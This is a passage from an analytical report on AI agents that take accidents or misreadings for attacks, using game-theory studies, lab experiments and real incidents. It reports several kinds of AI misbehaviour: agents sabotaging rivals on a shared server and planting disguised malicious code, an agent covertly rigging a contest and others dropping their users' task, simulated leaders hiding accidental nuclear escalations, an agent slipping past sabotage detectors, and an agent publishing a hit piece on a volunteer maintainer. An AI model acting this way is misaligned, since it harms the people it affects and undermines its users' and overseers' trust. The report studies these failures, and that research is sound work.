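Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a related objection to the work of Kim and colleagues, which Garg also co-wrote. The 33% figure rests on the assumption that a model that gets a question wrong is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. But some questions are harder than others, and some wrong answers are more tempting, so two models could choose the same wrong answer without sharing any special flaw. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboards with a statistical model that allows for these differences in difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

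That doesn't settle the matter, because Jo and colleagues had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, a question that exposes it will look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, but it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

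In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, different copies' deviations from their model's average answer to the same question were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Across questions, the correlation between copies' errors was 0.91, because the average answer was itself wrong, by different amounts on different questions.

The same thing can happen with delivery records. Suppose 2% of honest deliveries have an ambiguous record. Each copy independently misreads an ambiguous record half the time and never misreads a clear one. Each copy then has an error rate of 1%, and the correlation between two copies' errors is about 0.5. All five copies accuse an honest supplier about once in 1,600 honest deliveries, which is about six million times as often as if their errors were independent. The rate in the table is 1 in 200, even though the correlation is about the same, so the correlation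 between pairs isn't enough to predict how often a whole group will fail.

The agents' matching votes are weak evidence whether the agents share a flaw or the record is hard to read. The cause matters more when Alder decides what to do next. A different model might correct a shared flaw, but if the record would mislead any reader, Alder needs independent evidence.

### When many copies retaliate at once

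Shared errors can also lead many customers to accuse Birch at the same time. Suppose 1,000 firms buy from Birch, and their agents are all copies of one model with a false alarm rate of 1%. A port changes its paperwork, and every agent has to interpret the new form. On average, 10 agents will accuse Birch whether or not their errors are related. If the errors are independent, the number will almost always be below 20. If r = 0.5, there is a 1 in 200 chance that all 1,000 agents will accuse Birch. Birch could probably survive losing 10 customers for a week, but losing all of them might bankrupt it. Anyone who then looked up Birch's reputation would find 1,000 complaints that seemed to confirm one another.

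In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic observed copies of a model that could communicate all settle on the same strategy and defect at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures for this experiment and doesn't report that a misreading caused the defections, so the result is evidence that copies can act in unison, but not that they retaliate by mistake.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They set up programs that polled it 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. An agent that saw only the flood of requests could easily have mistaken it for an attack.

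Copies don't need to communicate for this to happen. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that many agents may work in the same codebase or visit the same popular website. If something there makes one agent misbehave, it could affect all of them. Anderson therefore recommends always monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

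Buyers who use different models could also shut out the same supplier. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm picked one of 20 language models at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the gap isn't a measure of error. But an applicant the models misjudged would have had little chance of finding a firm that judged differently.

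### When two copies are on opposite sides

Shared errors could also make peace easier. Suppose Alder's and Birch's agents are copies and both use contrite tit-for-tat. This strategy failed after the faulty scanner because each agent blamed the other. But if both rely on the same faulty log, they will both conclude that Birch failed to deliver. Birch's agent will then accept Alder's reprisal as deserved, and trade will resume in the third week, as it did after the broken truck.

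Birch's agent might be able to forgive Alder even if it knows the castings arrived. It could work out how a copy of itself would interpret a missing log entry and realise that Alder withheld the motors because of a misreading.

Game theorists distinguish between *public monitoring*, where all players see the same signal of what happened, and *private monitoring*, where each player sees a signal that the others don't. Even when a public signal is wrong, all players see the same error, so they can start and stop punishing at the same time. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, study the case in between, where each player has a private signal but can be almost certain that the others' signals match it. Two copies of a model reading the same log would be in roughly this position.

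Mailath and Morris prove that cooperation can survive small differences in the signals players privately receive if players respond only to a fixed number of recent signals. Their strategies must also form a strict equilibrium when signals are public, meaning that any player would do worse by changing strategy. Strategies with longer memories often break down.

GRIM, which never forgives a defection, is one example. Suppose Alder sees a bad signal that Birch doesn't, and withholds its motors from then on. In some versions of the game, good signals are more likely when one side is still cooperating than when neither is. If Alder keeps seeing good signals, it will become convinced that Birch never saw the bad one and is still delivering. Alder would then do better to stop punishing Birch, so GRIM is no longer an equilibrium. To benefit from their similarity, copies should therefore respond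 to the recent record rather than punish a defection forever.

Knowing that the other player is similar can encourage a model to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Without information about similarity, eight defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% but never at 100%. The game involved no misread moves, so it tested willingness to cooperate rather than forgiveness. Some models also cooperated in response to similarity scores that were random noise, which a hostile agent could exploit.

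This picture is probably too hopeful, mainly because opposed copies usually see different evidence about an event. Alder's agent sees that a log entry is missing, while Birch's sees a signed dispatch note. The high correlations between copies come from experiments that gave every copy the same input, so they probably overstate how often two trading partners' agents will make the same mistake.

Copies of a model can disagree even when they read the same record. Li, Wu and colleagues wrote 100 accounts of failed work between two agents, in which either the agent or its circumstances could be to blame, for *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026). Six models judged each account twice, once as the agent that failed and once as an outside observer. Changing the role changed the verdict in 26% to 39% of cases, depending on the model.

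For GPT-5.1, the figure was 26%. In 23 of the 100 accounts, it blamed circumstances when it was the agent and blamed the agent when it was the observer. It did the reverse in only 3. Random variation would have produced about as many changes in each direction, so most of the difference probably came from the role. Similarly, Birch's agent might blame the broken truck while its copy at Alder blamed Birch. The accounts were deliberately ambiguous, so copies would presumably agree more often about clearer cases. The bias may also be weaker than in people. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that copies of Llama 3.3 with different personas took more credit for successes than blame for failures, but by a smaller margin than human players did.

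*Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) found that shared errors didn't increase cooperation among people in a laboratory test. Volunteers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the report of each player's move was wrong 20% of the time, and both players saw both reports. In one version, the errors were independent. In the other, when two players made the same move, the reports were either both right or both wrong, so mismatched reports proved that one player had defected.

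People cooperated 78% of the time with shared errors and 79% without, although in theory shared errors should have made cooperation easier to sustain. Those who shared errors were much harsher when the reports didn't match. When a player had cooperated and the reports showed the player cooperating but the partner defecting, the player cooperated again in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 79% when errors were independent.

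Copies could make a similar mistake if they expect to agree. Alder's agent might assume that any copy of itself would read the delivery record as it does. If Birch's agent then truthfully insists that the castings arrived, Alder's agent may conclude that the other agent is lying.

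## Simulated conflicts in which AI agents took accidents for attacks

Even if Alder's scanner works and its agent reads every record correctly, the agent still has to work out why the castings are late. Researchers have made this the main difficulty in simulated conflicts, where something harmful has happened and an AI agent must judge the motive and choose a response. Unlike most tests of perception, these experiments also track whether suspicion leads to retaliation. But most of the harmful acts were real, so the experiments test for attribution errors and don't show how often an agent would respond to an attack that never took place.

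### Three agents and one server

In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. The program ran on a server that all three could reach, and at first none of the copies knew that the others existed. They worked for four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

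An agent that had installed its own version could return to find another agent's in its place. All the models quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they fought back. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that kept finding and shutting down rivals' work, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. These disguises could also mislead an agent that later found its work destroyed, because one of its two suspects might have planted evidence against the other.

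The outcome of the fights depended heavily on the model. Anthropic found that all three agents agreed to a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent ended the fight by locking the others out or the fight was never settled. Other runs ended when all but one of the agents gave up. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

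Every model first assumed the other agents were hostile, so that assumption can't explain why only some made peace. Those that did later realised that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile aims. In many of these runs, they left notes apologising, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

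The truce rate makes the newest model look more peaceful than it was. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first ended the fight by force, then reversed that action and negotiated. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. An agent can undo a lockout, but a truce would come too late if its response were irreversible.

Making peace could also mean abandoning the user's instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the Rust agent privately looked for a measure that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers conceded and gave up the task their users had set.

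It is hard to say how much of the original suspicion was mistaken. The agents were right that others were undoing their work, and their goals did conflict. They were wrong about the reason, but perhaps only at first, because once one agent began to sabotage the others, they had good grounds to think it hostile. Anthropic doesn't report how often the suspicion came before any sabotage, so a false alarm rate can't be calculated from the experiment. The agents also had administrator rights on the shared server, which made retaliation easy, and with ordinary permissions they might only have complained.

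### Accidents in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated conflicts in which some of the harmful acts were accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they would do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, with diplomatic protests and conventional attacks in between. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won.

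Any action from nuclear signalling upwards had a 5% to 15% chance of going wrong, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. When one did, the simulator replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. The side responsible learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the result. These were execution errors, like the breakdown of Birch's truck.

Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The simulator prompted the side responsible to consider admitting the accident, but no model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. Some models saw an advantage in leaving their opponents confused. After one accident, GPT-5.2 noted that its opponent might now expect GPT-5.2 to escalate unpredictably. Gemini decided to use the same impression of unpredictability to keep territory it had gained.

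Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances.

### Whether the suspicion was reasonable

When a model in these games escalated well beyond what it had announced, it usually did so on purpose. Payne counts how often each model's action was at least 50 points above its announcement, on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. This happened on 17.8% of Claude's turns, 24.2% of Gemini's and 9.9% of GPT-5.2's, or roughly 105 times in the whole tournament. Even if all 46 accidents were among them, the other 59 were deliberate. An opponent that assumed every such jump was deliberate would have been right at least 56% of the time.

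Claude gave its opponents particularly good reason to suspect it. Its low-level actions rarely went further than it had announced, but 70% of its actions in the middle of the scale did, as did 60% of those near the top.

Still, a 56% chance would not be enough for Alder's agent, which needs to be 80% sure before it seizes Birch's deposit. The models seem not to have considered an accident at all, which was a bigger mistake than guessing aggression.

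The simulation encouraged the models to take accidents for attacks. Each turn, the models saw a list of what their opponent had recently announced and done. Large nuclear escalations beyond the announcement also went onto a second list in the briefing, under a heading that called them significant past deceptions. They could influence assessments for ten turns or more. A large enough accident would have gone onto this list too, labeled as a deception. One side's briefing also described the enemy leader as erratic and prone to dramatic escalation.

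Keeping quiet about accidents made more sense in these simulations than it would in trade. One side's gain in territory was the other's loss, and an accidental escalation could win territory for the side that made it. An admission might also have achieved little, since the models' announcements matched their actions only 50% to 75% of the time. Birch, by contrast, gains nothing from a broken truck and wants to keep its customer, so its agent has a good reason to explain.

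The simulation doesn't provide a rate of retaliation against accidents. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow into the next turn, but this figure combines accidents with deliberate acts. It may also reflect a general reluctance to back down, since no model ever chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved some kind of concession.

In two games, an accident caused all-out nuclear war without any misreading by the opponent. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign, with several tactical strikes, in the other. The simulator escalated both choices to all-out nuclear war. Each game ended on that turn, before the opponent could interpret the accident, so better judgment on its part would not have helped. GPT-5.2 could have avoided the outcome only by staying further from the top of the scale, where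 a small accidental escalation was enough to cause all-out war.

### Repeated games with mistakes

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is closer to Alder and Birch's situation because both sides gain if they return to cooperation. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which GPT-4 played ten rounds against a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. When told that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3.

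GPT-4 may have refused to forgive because it was exploiting its partner, rather than because it lacked an innocent explanation for the defection and mistakenly believed the partner was hostile. In another version, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and it defected in every round. This earned it the most points, since the partner never retaliated.

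In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how models' strategies perform when real accidents happen. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, to write complete strategies for the game that were cooperative, aggressive or neutral. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into a program, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. In some tournaments, every move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

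The table shows the average points per round when two of a model's cooperative strategies played each other. The researchers used three kinds of prompt: a description of the game, the same description followed by a request to criticise and improve the strategy, and a story with the same structure as the game, such as a negotiation over trade rules.

| Model and prompt | Without errors | With 10% of moves flipped |
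|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, game description | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, with self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, story | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, game description | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with self-criticism | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story | 2.64 | 2.51 |

With this many flipped moves, two players who always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 points, and two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25. GPT-4o's strategies scored well above tit-for-tat, so they must have left some defections unpunished. With two of the three prompts, Claude's strategies did worse than tit-for-tat, and Willis and colleagues estimate that about half of all rounds ended in mutual defection. Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals. This may have prolonged the retaliation, since a flipped move usually leaves one player behind, and a strategy that tries to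 catch up will keep defecting.

Claude did much better when it had planned for a story, and Willis and colleagues suggest that this helped it allow for accidents. If so, a test using abstract games may exaggerate how harshly an agent would treat a late delivery. Also, unlike Alder's agent, a fixed program can't ask its partner what happened.

Accidents also helped players that really were hostile. The researchers simulated populations of 12 players, with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral ones, in which successful types gradually replaced the others. When Claude had written the strategies with self-criticism, aggressive players took over in 16% of simulations without errors and 37% with them. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 19% to 28%. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make the case for retaliation less clear, because a defection is surely deliberate only in a game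 without them. As the theory of forgiveness predicts, players that forgive more accidents therefore also miss more attacks.

### How one model mistook retaliation for aggression

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined how a model's judgement of its opponent developed as it reasoned. The model was fairly small, with 14 billion parameters, and wrote out its reasoning before choosing each move. It played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed strategies, without knowing which one it faced. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers measured which strategy the model attributed to its opponent and which move it favoured.

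Reasoning made the model more likely to choose the best move against four of the strategies, but tit-for-tat was the exception. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate, yet the probability that the model would do so fell from 71% before it reasoned to 35% afterwards. It identified tit-for-tat correctly only about half the time. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong answer, it had held the right one earlier but changed it while reasoning.

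Tit-for-tat never defects first, so each of its defections was a response to one by the model. The model identified the moves correctly but inferred the wrong reason for them. As mutual defections built up, it increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects. The model's average probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. Each defection brought another in return, which made the mistaken belief look better supported.

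This wasn't entirely the model's fault, because it could see only the last ten rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, it could no longer see how the defection began, and a tit-for-tat player looked the same as one that always defects.

The model could have tested whether its opponent was playing tit-for-tat or always defecting by cooperating for two rounds. The game used Axelrod's payoffs, and the prompt gave a 70% chance of continuing after each round. Compared with continued defection, cooperating for two rounds would lose an average of 1.7 points against a player that always defects. Against tit-for-tat, it would restore cooperation and gain an average of 3.7 points. If those are the only two possibilities, the test raises the model's expected score whenever the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above 32%. In the last ten rounds, the model put that chance at 43% on average. That average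 is misleading because the model tended to be fairly sure it faced tit-for-tat in some games and to have ruled it out in others.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity for words it was disposed to produce. In 74% of rounds, they found words such as "exploit" that did not appear in its written reasoning. These words don't necessarily indicate fear, because they were more common against a player that always cooperated than against one that always defected. The model may have been thinking about exploiting the other player. Larger models may also behave differently, and the opponents in these games made no accidental moves.

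### Apologies between agents

If Birch's agent can explain the broken truck before Alder retaliates, the two firms may avoid a feud. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do after an apology. They assigned two copies of a model an outcome from the prisoner's dilemma, such as one defecting while the other cooperated. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

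GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after exploiting a partner, and then cooperated 96% and 99% of the time. The exploited partners often retaliated even though the apology looked sincere. GPT-5.5 partners cooperated in about 66% of these cases and Gemini partners in 46%.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner by taking on some of the partner's penalty points. The table shows how often exploited agents defected in the next round, and how often both agents cooperated after the exploiting agent apologised.

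| Model | Exploited agents that defected | Both cooperated after a paid apology | Both cooperated after an unpaid apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.3% | 29 of 29 | only one case |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.7% | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.3% | 1 of 30 | no cases |

Retaliation rates in the same situation ranged from 3.3% to 98.3% across models, so one model's rate is a poor predictor of another's. A single model's rate can also vary widely between experiments. Exploited GPT-5.5 agents defected about ten times as often in the first experiment as in the second.

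Compensation seems to have helped Gemini, but it may have hurt Claude. The agents chose when to pay, so Ufeoshi and colleagues can't say whether the payments caused the difference. To find out, researchers would have to assign the payments at random.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes one case in which a concession did restore cooperation. Two agents each chose a quantity, and a larger choice by one reduced the other's profit. In round 6, the simulator raised one agent's quantity to 5.625, and the other retaliated by choosing 5. In round 7, the simulator cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5 as an apology. The other then returned to 3.75, the quantity that would earn the pair the most if both chose it. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often agents forgive.

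Some of the defections after apologies may not have been retaliation. In the experiments by Ufeoshi and colleagues, the agents chose between Option A (defection) and Option B (cooperation). Claude and Mistral sometimes urged their partners to choose Option A together and described this as cooperating. In the second experiment, Mistral did so in all 30 cases where it had cooperated and its partner had defected, and then chose Option A every time. Mistral may have misread the payoffs, which would be a misparsed observation, or it may have been manipulating its partner, but the partner would see the same defection either way.

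None of these apologies was for an accident. Ufeoshi and colleagues told each agent which option it had chosen, so an agent that had defected couldn't truthfully say that its truck had broken down. Their experiments therefore don't show whether an agent would believe an honest excuse or how often a dishonest one would fool it.

Apologies would probably help even less after a perception error such as the faulty scan, because each side then thinks the other has exploited it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely apologised in that position, while Mistral nearly always apologised but usually defected in the next round. Birch's agent would do better to send proof that the castings arrived.

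## Cases from running systems

Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which can prove they are friendly by answering a radar's challenge with a code. In March 2003, an American missile battery in Kuwait challenged a British Tornado jet, got no reply and shot it down.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The battery used Patriot, an air defence system in which a computer classifies whatever the radar tracks. Patriot is a predecessor of today's AI agents, but it followed rules programmed by engineers rather than learning from data, and it shared the decision to fire with people. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied Patriot's use in Iraq for the army, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

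The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado, which was descending towards its base, as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) coming straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, lists several causes. The classification rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The aircraft's IFF system had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not show. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited,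 the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

This was a perception error, since the battery mistook the Tornado's flight home for an attack. The missing reply had the same effect as a missing entry in Alder's delivery log, because under the rules, the lack of a friendly signal was a sign of hostility. There was also a kind of distribution shift, since Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

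It is less clear how much the crew decided. Hammond and colleagues describe operators who could have overridden the system but didn't, while the Ministry of Defence describes a crew that launched the missile. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence.

After this accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could recheck a target before Patriot fired. Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also detected a missile and concluded that it was under attack. Each report made the others more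 confident. But the batteries used the same kind of equipment, so their agreement was weak evidence, as agreement between copies of one AI model would be.

Accounts of the firing differ. According to the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the officer in charge only wanted to prepare, and ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so readying a launcher made it fire. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because the officer either didn't know about that setting or forgot it under pressure. Hawley also attributes the false track to radar interference, which the official summary doesn't mention. The Defense Science Board warns that such incidents often leave too little data to establish exactly what went wrong.

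The board's figures give a rough idea of how accurate Patriot was. With 41,000 flights and about 60 batteries, there were millions of chances for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft. Even with only a million observations, two wrongful firings would be an error rate of 2 in a million. Yet Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so real attacks were so rare that friendly aircraft made up 18% of the targets.

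The reverse happened in a third incident, when an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile site. The board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot. But people also make such mistakes. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified two American jets and hit one, and investigators blamed the captain, according to Task & Purpose.

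### A false accusation in the AI Village

Language models have made a similar mistake in a game. AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on different companies' models share a group chat. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a lasting memory. In March 2026, the Village's 12 agents had to build a role-playing game together while looking out for saboteurs.

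AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) describes an exercise in which every agent privately rolled a die each morning, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the RPG they were developing without getting caught. The agents could hold up to four meetings a day and vote to exclude a suspect until the next morning. At the end of the day, everyone was supposed to reveal their role.

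On the first day, technical problems kept GPT-5 rather quiet, and the other agents grew wary of it. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the white space pattern of a script GPT-5 had written. The agents voted unanimously against GPT-5, which was apologetic. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* notes that GPT-5 was not a saboteur on any day.

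The agents' first error was to attribute GPT-5's silence to guilt when a technical fault had caused it. Its silence on the first day was also useless as evidence about the second day, because every agent had rolled the die again.

The white space was hardly better evidence. DeepSeek either hallucinated the pattern or found one that may have been a coincidence, turned up by what Tekofsky describes as a brute-force search for any reason to accuse GPT-5. Suppose such a search would find an egg in every saboteur's script and in half of all innocent ones. The chance that GPT-5 was a saboteur would then rise only from 17%, the chance of rolling a 1, to 29%.

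The organisers had told the agents to expect saboteurs, and with 12 agents there was an 89% chance of at least one on any day. A wrong vote also did little harm, since the team lost only one member for the rest of the day. Some suspicion was reasonable, and the same agents might be much less suspicious in an ordinary workplace. But the rules don't explain why the agents picked GPT-5.

The unanimous vote adds little evidence against the accused agent. The agents ran on different models, but their verdicts weren't independent if they relied on DeepSeek's accusation. Any real saboteur also had a reason to vote against an innocent agent.

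The group missed some real sabotage later in the game. The agents had written programs that searched new code for words related to eggs. Claude Opus 4.6 got past these programs by drawing an egg shape with the code that controls the page's appearance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also added a reference to eggs without being detected.

Tekofsky observes that a less capable agent's mistakes can look like deliberate sabotage to a more capable one. Several agents did things that could confuse the others. For example, Gemini 2.5 fumbled a code review, and DeepSeek itself hallucinated a die roll. Tekofsky mentions other false accusations but doesn't count them. According to the hobby blog intentionallydense, DeepSeek-V3.2 also proposed looking for quiet players in a game of Mafia, where players try to identify hidden killers. Two games are too few to show that the model habitually distrusts quiet agents.

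### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a software developer who volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for AI agents, and had been offering code to open-source projects. Shambaugh had closed its contribution to matplotlib because the task was meant for humans.

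The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) quotes the agent's comment, which accused him of "gatekeeping behavior" and prejudice. According to Mossdorf's *WTF*, the agent complained in the post that Shambaugh had rejected its 36% speed improvement although his own 25% improvement had been fine. A day later the agent published a second post, admitting that it had crossed a line and promising to read projects' guidelines more carefully.

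The agent was right that Shambaugh had rejected its code because it was an AI, but it was wrong about his motive, so this looks like an attribution error. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the work for its volunteers. He had also set this task aside to help beginners learn, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth including, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone.

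It's harder to tell whether the agent really concluded that Shambaugh was hostile. It may have accused him of prejudice just to pressure him into accepting the code. In an interview for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh suggests that the model was playing the character its instructions described, and that people on the internet often lash out the same way.

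### How far a human shaped the attack

At first, Shambaugh didn't know whether someone had told the agent to attack him. Its activity log showed that it had published the post 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous work. No person could have steered it for that long without a break, but someone could still have ordered the post. Willison also notes that it's easy to prompt an agent to do this kind of thing.

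The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. In an account summarised in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator said they had set the agent up to find projects, write code and submit it on a schedule, and usually sent it only short messages such as "Respond how you want." The operator denied requesting the post or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

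The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down, not to let humans or AI bully it, and not to be an asshole. An agent that expects bullying may be quicker to see it in an ordinary rejection, even though nothing in these instructions ordered it to attack anyone. So a human probably influenced both how the agent read the rejection and how it responded, even without asking for the post.

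Shambaugh told Weiss that the operator's account was "more probable than not", but no one has independently confirmed it. The agent could edit its own personality file, so the published version doesn't show who wrote each line. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The Decoder's account doesn't identify the model that wrote the post, so the case isn't evidence against any particular model.

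The apology didn't undo the damage. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article with invented quotes from him, and later admitted that AI had produced them. He had to correct false statements by two AI systems, though only the agent had attacked him.

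### The limits of case reports

These cases show that such errors happen outside laboratory tests, but not how often. The attack on Shambaugh doesn't show whether one rejected contribution in a thousand leads to an attack or one in ten million, because nobody has counted the rejections that agents accepted without complaint.

Even the Patriot figures give only a rough estimate of how often wrongful firings occur. If each flight carried the same independent risk, two wrongful firings in 41,000 flights would be consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. The uncertainty is greater than this range suggests, because the two accidents shared causes and conditions will differ in other wars.

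Journalists and researchers also tend to pick striking cases, as with the traces from the simulated vending business. This can make retaliation seem a much more common response to misreading than it is. Suppose agents misread 1,000 harmless acts as hostile, retaliating after 10 and asking for an explanation after the other 990. If five of the retaliations and one of the requests for an explanation are reported, five of the six reported cases will involve retaliation, even though it followed only 1% of the misreadings.

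Harm also goes unreported when an agent acts on a false suspicion without saying so. If Alder's agent wrongly decides that Birch is a thief and buys castings elsewhere, Birch loses a customer and may never learn why. Published cases could therefore make open retaliation look more common than it is and leave out many false suspicions.

In the matplotlib case, a researcher could begin to estimate a rate, because Shambaugh published the agent's activity data and the agent kept submitting code to other projects after the attack. The researcher could count how many of its contributions maintainers closed and check how it responded each time. That rate would describe only one agent, which had an unusually combative personality file. Estimating the rate for agents in general would require a random sample of rejected contributions from many agents, including rejections after which nothing happened.

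## How the error rates compare with human ones

Alder could go back to having a person place its orders. To compare a person's error rate with its agent's fairly, it would need to measure both on the same task, in the same unit and with the same information. Suppose that its last purchasing clerk wrongly suspected honest suppliers 2% of the time, while its agent does so 1% of the time. The agent may still not be the better judge. The clerk may have handled the difficult deliveries and the agent the routine ones. One rate may be per delivery and the other per document. The clerk could also walk to the loading dock and look for the crate, while the agent sees only the log.

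It also needs the misses. Suppose the clerk caught 70% of real thefts and the agent catches 50%. Psychologists measure how well an observer can tell two things apart, regardless of how readily the observer raises an alarm, with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(a)

Here H is the share of real defections that the observer catches, a is the false alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The clerk scores 2.58 and the agent 2.33. The agent is slightly worse at telling thefts from accidents, but it raises half as many false alarms because it is more reluctant to raise an alarm. If the measure's assumptions hold, a stricter clerk could cut the false alarm rate to 1% and still catch 60% of thefts.

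### How often people misjudge a move they cannot see

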